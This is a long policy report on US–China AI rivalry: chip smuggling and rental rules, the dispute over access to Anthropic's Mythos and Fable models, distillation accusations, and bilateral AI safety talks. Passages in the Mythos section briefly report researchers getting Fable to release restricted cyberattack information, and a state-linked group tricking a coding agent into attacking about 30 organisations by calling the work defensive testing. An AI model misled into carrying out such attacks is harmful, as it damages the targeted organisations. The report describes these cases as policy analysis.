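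The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the early December agreement that cleared the MATCH Act for the final text of the defence bill covered all three bills. Both chambers still had to pass it. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little as long as he keeps to that position. But it would stop him from offering the chips to Xi in a trade deal before the middle of 2028.

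## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. Smugglers have carried chips into China through other countries. This breaks American law, but China does not forbid selling the chips once they arrive. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. American rules seemed to allow this until 19 November 2026, when a new rule restricted it.

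### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power at the time and three times what China obtained from legal H20 imports.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Indictments and news reports allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, which would make the total equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China reduces this to about 530,000. The second calculation starts with dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number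 of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), adds an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer, and gets about 700,000.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The same allegations would imply about 350,000 H100s before the discounts if four-fifths of diversion had come to light, and 2.8 million if only a tenth had. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

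Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and both a later ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's dealer calculation build on its work. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and calculated from the sellers' stated stock that they held about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

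China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $25,000 a chip, that would be nearly 130,000 H100s smuggled through Malaysia. The gap is only supporting evidence, because trade records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods in transit.

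### Megaspeed and the prosecutions

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The larger, equal to about 141,000 H100s, concerns the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and brokers took most of the rest there too. When Epoch AI published its list in April 2026, courts had not yet tested most of the allegations. An exception is the much smaller Hao Global case, which ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

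The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect that it also diverted some to China. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, more than any other buyer in the region. Those imports contained at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI uses the difference, 50,000, as its figure for the case. The missing processors may have gone to China, or may be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have smuggled none.

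The US government opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore is also investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its processors.

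On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips. BIS can list a company without proving that it broke the law. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Financial Times reported that Apex had financed Megaspeed's business through a Malaysian subsidiary, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

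The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why they had taken so long. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the former official Chris McGuire points out that Megaspeed's listing lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods, which could matter because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever they are made.

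### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at their subsidiaries abroad, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates. ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could apparently rent them from a Malaysian owner. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

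Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS did not ban the practice, and renting kept growing. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Twenty-four per cent of the institute's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 million, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

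Customers can carry their data abroad instead of sending it over a network. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, engineers from one Chinese company reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, where they planned to train AI models on American chips and bring the results home.

### What the new rule requires

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". This is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips made available to them. The limit also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, and it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*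 (2026) works out how much hardware exceeds the limit:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

BIS also applies the rule to data centres that already have their chips. If a centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that indirect access counts too, for example when a Singapore company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

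BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single pool, whether cables or software link them. An owner therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing 1,500 H100s between two linked sites. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 at one site and 700 at an unconnected one, if neither site had other Chinese customers. Unconnected sites are of little use for a large training run, but they can serve users adequately because each can run its own copy of the model. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than the use of finished models.

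A separate provision requires a licence for nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The 12-million limit still applies if the American company rents chips there to Chinese customers.

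Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt from that limit if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption may help online shops and social media companies, but it relies on a customer's declared use, which BIS has long found hard to check.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The United Arab Emirates keeps favourable terms for shipments, including a presumption of approval for most licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

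Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case but has not published its criteria or explained what happens to a centre that applies in time and is still waiting in February. Many centres could be in that position, since BIS has lost licensing staff and took months to process the H200 applications.

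The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. But it capped chip imports for most of the world, whereas the new limit applies only to computing power for companies from the embargoed countries and Macau. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, as TSMC did when Huawei obtained TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

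### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now reads the phrase to include chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

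This test can give a different result from the new limit, so an exporter has to check both. A Chinese company renting 600 of a centre's 1,000 H100s is below 12 million TPP but uses more than half the capacity. One renting 5,000 of 20,000 uses only a quarter of the capacity but is far above 12 million TPP.

The 2023 text may support BIS's reading, but BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for a bill to extend its powers to remote access suggested otherwise. BIS would have had less need for the bill if it already had those powers. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. BIS can argue that it is regulating how people use exported chips, which is more plausible than claiming the power to regulate computing services in general.

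### The gap between 758 chips and 75,000

The new limit is about a hundredth of the 75,000 H200s that the Commerce Department cleared some Chinese companies to buy. At a third of peak speed, roughly what DeepSeek achieved, 758 H100s would take about five months to train DeepSeek-V3. They would take more than eight years to do the amount of computation that Epoch AI speculatively estimates was used to train GPT-5. 75,000 H200s would take about a month, if a company could make them all work together.

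The comparison is not quite fair, because BIS approved the 75,000 after reviewing an application, whereas 758 is the point at which it starts to require an application for rentals. Shipping even one H200 to China requires a licence, so the rental rule is more lenient for small quantities. BIS could also approve large rentals.

The gap still makes it hard to explain American policy as a consistent effort to limit China's computing power. Renting out a chip should worry Washington less than selling the same chip, because an owner in Malaysia can cut off a tenant but the United States cannot recall a chip from Shanghai. One justification for the rule is that rented chips include Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which Trump has refused to sell to China, but that does not explain why the rule also covers the H200.

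A better explanation may be that different officials made the two policies. The Commerce Department ran the H200 sales, but its bureau BIS said in *News and Updates* that the rental rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as evidence of a split within the government. BIS's first licence decisions will clarify the rule's aim. If BIS lets Tencent rent as many H200s in Malaysia as Tencent may buy for use in China, the rule will mostly serve to show Washington who is using the chips. If it refuses, Washington will be stopping Tencent from renting chips in Malaysia that it lets the company buy for use in China.

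### Early effects and foreign reactions

The rule is only weeks old, and the evidence so far is mainly cancelled plans and companies' expectations. Moonshot prefers to rent chips abroad for training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report that Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all its overseas computing power. According to Reuters' source, Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot may keep some overseas computing power, because the rule allows small rentals and BIS may license larger ones. The company has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The 12-million limit also applies in Europe, but data centres there do not face the extra licence requirement for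 the five countries.

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Financial Times, so the rule is also affecting customers with no Chinese connection.

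The damage will probably vary by company. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, some of which combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable.

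Malaysia had already tightened its own controls. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore also began investigating Megaspeed before the rule. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing, so both governments have reason to cooperate.

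The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and said the rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". This complaint, like China's objection to the foreign direct product rule, is stronger than the general claim to a right to buy chips, because the rule can stop a Malaysian owner from renting out chips in Malaysia. Many owners also bought their chips when BIS's advice suggested that renting them out was allowed.

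### How a data centre could identify its customers

Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows a licence is needed, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This gives data centres a reason to investigate customers they would otherwise gladly accept.

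Company registers can reveal an openly Chinese subsidiary, but are less useful against a company designed to hide its parent. Megaspeed's listed parent, Swiftdata, is also in Singapore. Financing can also give an outsider influence over a company without shares, as Apex's reported arrangement with Megaspeed might have done. A data centre would therefore need to check who pays a customer's bills, guarantees its loans and can appoint its managers, as banks do when they look for hidden owners. It would need the same information about any company to which the customer resells computing power.

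The owner can also monitor how a customer uses the chips. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas demand from a model's users rises and falls during the day. The owner may be able to detect training from these patterns, but not whom the model is for. Login locations can help with that, but there may be no connection from China if engineers bring the data with them on disks, as in the Malaysian case.

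Counting chips can help detect smuggling, but it is less useful for identifying who rents them. Nvidia's inventory showed that Megaspeed had fewer processors on its sites than it had imported, but it could not show who was using the rest. Malaysia's disclosure requirement could expose similar gaps, because 50,000 missing processors would leave electricity use noticeably lower than expected. It would be little help in finding a hidden tenant with 800 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt, inside a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. The proposed Chip Security Act has the same limit, since tracking a chip to Johor does not reveal who is renting it.

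A careful owner can probably identify most large customers that do not disguise themselves, and the new presumption makes it risky not to try. Customers could still use intermediaries or divide their work among unconnected sites. But supplying the estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents now rented in lots below the limit would take more than 1,400 data centres, so evasion on the present scale would be hard to hide.

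## Access to the strongest American models: the Mythos dispute

Chips help a country build AI models over months or years, while access to a finished model gives it that model's abilities immediately. Until 2026 the US government focused on chips, apart from a 2025 control on model weights that it never enforced. Access to models became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model so good at breaking into software that the company would not release it to the public.

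### What Mythos can do

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a computer or take it over. Only a few experts have been able to find the well-hidden ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working attack code on its first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time.

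Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave the preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted better safeguards before offering models of this class widely.

### The request in Singapore

The same month, on the sidelines of a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic officials to give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The request was not an official demand from the Chinese government, according to a New York Times report reprinted in La Nación as *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. American officials thought it practically certain that Beijing had approved and directed the approach, but the report gives no evidence for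 this, and a Chinese embassy spokesman said he was not familiar with the exchange. Chinese officials themselves made a similar case, arguing that China needs such models to find flaws in its software, especially in critical infrastructure.

The refusal followed existing policy. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies abroad that China might control, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026). The truce that suspended the US government's similar affiliates rule did not bind Anthropic.

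This limits what China could gain from its trade complaint. WTO rules bind governments, so even if China won on every point, an American company could still turn Chinese customers away.

### The June letter

Shortly before 12 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon researchers got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive warned the administration. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it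 switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models can also do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted only after he refused. Officials reportedly also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the technique, but Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that Anthropic denied the White House had raised the issue. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*,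 2026).

According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* by keepingpacenews, security experts objected in a letter that other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities. That may be true for the simple flaws in the Amazon case, but it is unlikely to be true of everything Mythos can do, since government testers later found that even the newer Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

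The letter also depended on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights. The government could respond that a rival can collect enough of Fable's answers to train a copy. But the rules allow foreign nationals in the United States to receive finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code.

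The letter applied to every country, although one of its legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic already barred Chinese customers, so the new restriction mainly affected allies. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

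### Trusted partners

A few days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). G7 countries could then use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

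On 26 June Washington relaxed the ban, allowing selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, although some coding tasks now go to a weaker model, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). Anthropic also began working with the government to offer Mythos to foreign partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

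The government still influences who may use new models. At its request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company or the government chose who gets access, and there is no published rule for how officials decide.

A trusted-partner scheme is close to the opposite of equal access, because it would favour countries on good terms with Washington. It would also give other governments a reason to look for alternatives. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, treat this as a response to the American order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so at most the timing and the advertising were a response. Better evidence of lost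 trust comes from Singapore, where a member of parliament asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

### Whether China needs the model for defence

By August, Chinese officials feared that models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for normal purposes, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Standard. The fear is reasonable. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, and former American officials told The New York Times that Washington hoped to use the model to get into sensitive Chinese networks.

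Beijing has prepared possible countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acts against Chinese ones. Such sanctions would do little commercial damage to Anthropic, which does not operate in China. On 31 August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that China had publicly rebuked the company and set conditions for AI talks with the United States.

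The defensive argument for access reflects a real need, because Chinese banks and hospitals also use Linux and the major web browsers, and their engineers will find flaws in them more slowly than an attacker who has Mythos. But a user who finds a flaw in Linux can repair their own machines, keep the flaw secret and use it against everyone else.

A promise to use the model only for defence would also be hard to check. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive testing, then used it against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Washington's reported use of Mythos raises the same doubt about American promises. China's argument therefore shows that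 it needs protection, but not that giving it the model would be safe.

Sharing the flaws without the model would meet part of the need. Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain the software and publishes the details after a fix is ready. Anyone in China who installs the update is protected against those flaws. But updates take time to install, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. The partners also have little reason to examine software used only in China, such as the control systems of its power grid.

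An independent body could run the model on such software and return only the results. Anthropic has suggested that a body like this might eventually take over large security projects, though it has not proposed including China. Beijing would have to hand over the code of its most sensitive systems to people using an American model, and Washington would have to help fix vulnerabilities that its own agencies might want to exploit. Chinese open-source software would be easier to start with, because its code is already public and people in other countries use it too.

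China can also use its own models. In the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, but it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them. Chinese defenders have a weaker tool, and being refused Mythos puts them at a disadvantage while that gap lasts.

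None of this explains why a company in Shanghai may not use Fable 5 to translate contracts. China's complaint about such ordinary uses is stronger than its defensive argument, because they carry much less danger of hacking. Distillation is a better American reason than hacking for refusing them.

### The distillation accusations

Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models using new, disguised methods.

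On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns also let foreign developers strip safety protections from the resulting models, according to ASIS International. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with American companies, developing defences and exploring ways to hold those responsible to account. It imposes no sanctions and names no companies. On 22 April a House committee had approved a bill that would require a public list of offenders and allow the president to freeze their assets. After the memorandum, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation.

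The evidence comes mostly from the American companies that say Chinese labs copied them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any Chinese lab depends on distillation. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million answers the labs reportedly copied would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could be valuable in post-training, where a small number of good answers can improve a model considerably.

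China's replies have been combative. In May, the Communist Party's main journal described Western AI measures as a "systematic ecosystem blockade", according to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures".

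Legal access would not end this dispute, because a paying customer can also save a model's answers and train on them. Anthropic could limit how much each customer uses, but it would need to know which accounts belong to the same company.

### Controlling a model and controlling a chip

| What the user gets | Can the user copy it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier watch its use? |
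|---|---|---|---|
| A chip sold to China | Not without an advanced factory | No | Very little |
| A chip rented abroad | Not without an advanced factory | Yes | Partly, from power use and network traffic |
| A model used over the internet | Partly, by distillation | Yes, within hours | Yes, but the user's identity may be false |
| A model's published weights | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No |

Inspectors can check a chip's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need these physical checks, and that an online model has only accounts, whose owners can easily disguise their location. The June letter also did not stop an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it leaves out how much the supplier can see. Anthropic keeps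 Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, whereas Nvidia cannot see what a smuggled H100 is calculating.

Withdrawing a model is also quick, as Anthropic showed in June, but customers who lose access keep the answers they already have, including any flaws the model found. Weights are much harder to control, and China's draft export rules treat them more strictly than use through a website. Woodward and Rogoyski compare weights to encryption software, which spread in the 1990s despite American export controls because copying it cost almost nothing.

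The power to withdraw a service also encourages other countries to build their own. The same paper notes that the United States could deny other countries its GPS satellite navigation in a crisis, and that Europe and China each built a rival system. Even if Anthropic granted China's request for access to Mythos, Washington could cut it off at any time. Chinese engineers would also have to send the code of the systems they wanted to protect to an American company that reportedly works with American intelligence. Monitoring China's use of Mythos would make access safer for the United States but much less useful to China for defending its most sensitive networks.

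## US–China government talks on AI safety

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after the first American chip rule. They held no second round for more than two years. Since the talks resumed in 2026, the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Critics of the chip controls argue that the controls hinder this work, because China has little reason to trust a government that is trying to slow it down. Supporters of the controls argue that China negotiates because it is behind in AI.

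### Geneva, Lima and the lapse of 2025

The Geneva meeting followed from an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco. The US government called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that former Biden officials have since said the Chinese side tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the chip controls.

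This is the most direct evidence that the controls have obstructed safety talks, although it comes only from the American side. The dispute did not prevent a modest agreement six months later. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts. The chip controls were still in force, and within weeks Washington added the limits on high-bandwidth memory. But the Lima statement did not require either country to give up weapons or admit inspectors, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept more demanding commitments under the same conditions.

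After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments never put the planned second round on their agenda. Fudan University dates the standstill from the change of administration and does not blame the chip controls. That year also brought the tariff war, the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 and China's restrictions on rare earths, so it is hard to say how much the chip rules contributed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

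### Which meeting counts as the first

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry announcement reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the strongest models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals. This aim is easier to agree on than most because it doesn't require either government to restrain itself.

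Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI.

News reports differ on which US–China AI talks were the first. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* called the planned September talks the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, while Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* in one place puts the first discussions in November. The official statements are more consistent. China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the "first dialogue" on AI, but only the first under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China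 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and call the November meeting its "next exchange". The White House fact sheet uses the same phrase, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The Geneva talks were therefore the first AI dialogue between the two governments. The New York talks were the first under Trump and the first held through the trade channel, and both governments seem to count them as the start of the new series.

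The trade channel assigned AI safety to officials who also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths. Brookings recommends instead that technical experts from the relevant agencies meet regularly to share plans and research, without trading concessions, and that any talks on export controls proceed separately.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the AI Dialogue and an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence"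 for AI, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports.

Chip controls hardly came up in public. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that in that week's trade talks the US had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". Greer attended the New York meeting and said nobody had raised export controls in the AI discussion. Kyle Chan of Brookings found this strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. In The Korea Times, Chan attributes the change mainly to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. The consultant Paul Triolo suspects that Beijing privately sought assurances against new controls, and that neither side would admit to progress because critics at home would call it a concession.

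If China received any such assurance, it did not last long. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips, three days before Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, called for coordination on AI safety risks and did not mention chips.

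The US described a stronger commitment from the Shenzhen talks than China did. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's more general version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Unless China confirms Bessent's wording, it is safer to treat the military commitment as an American description of the conversation.

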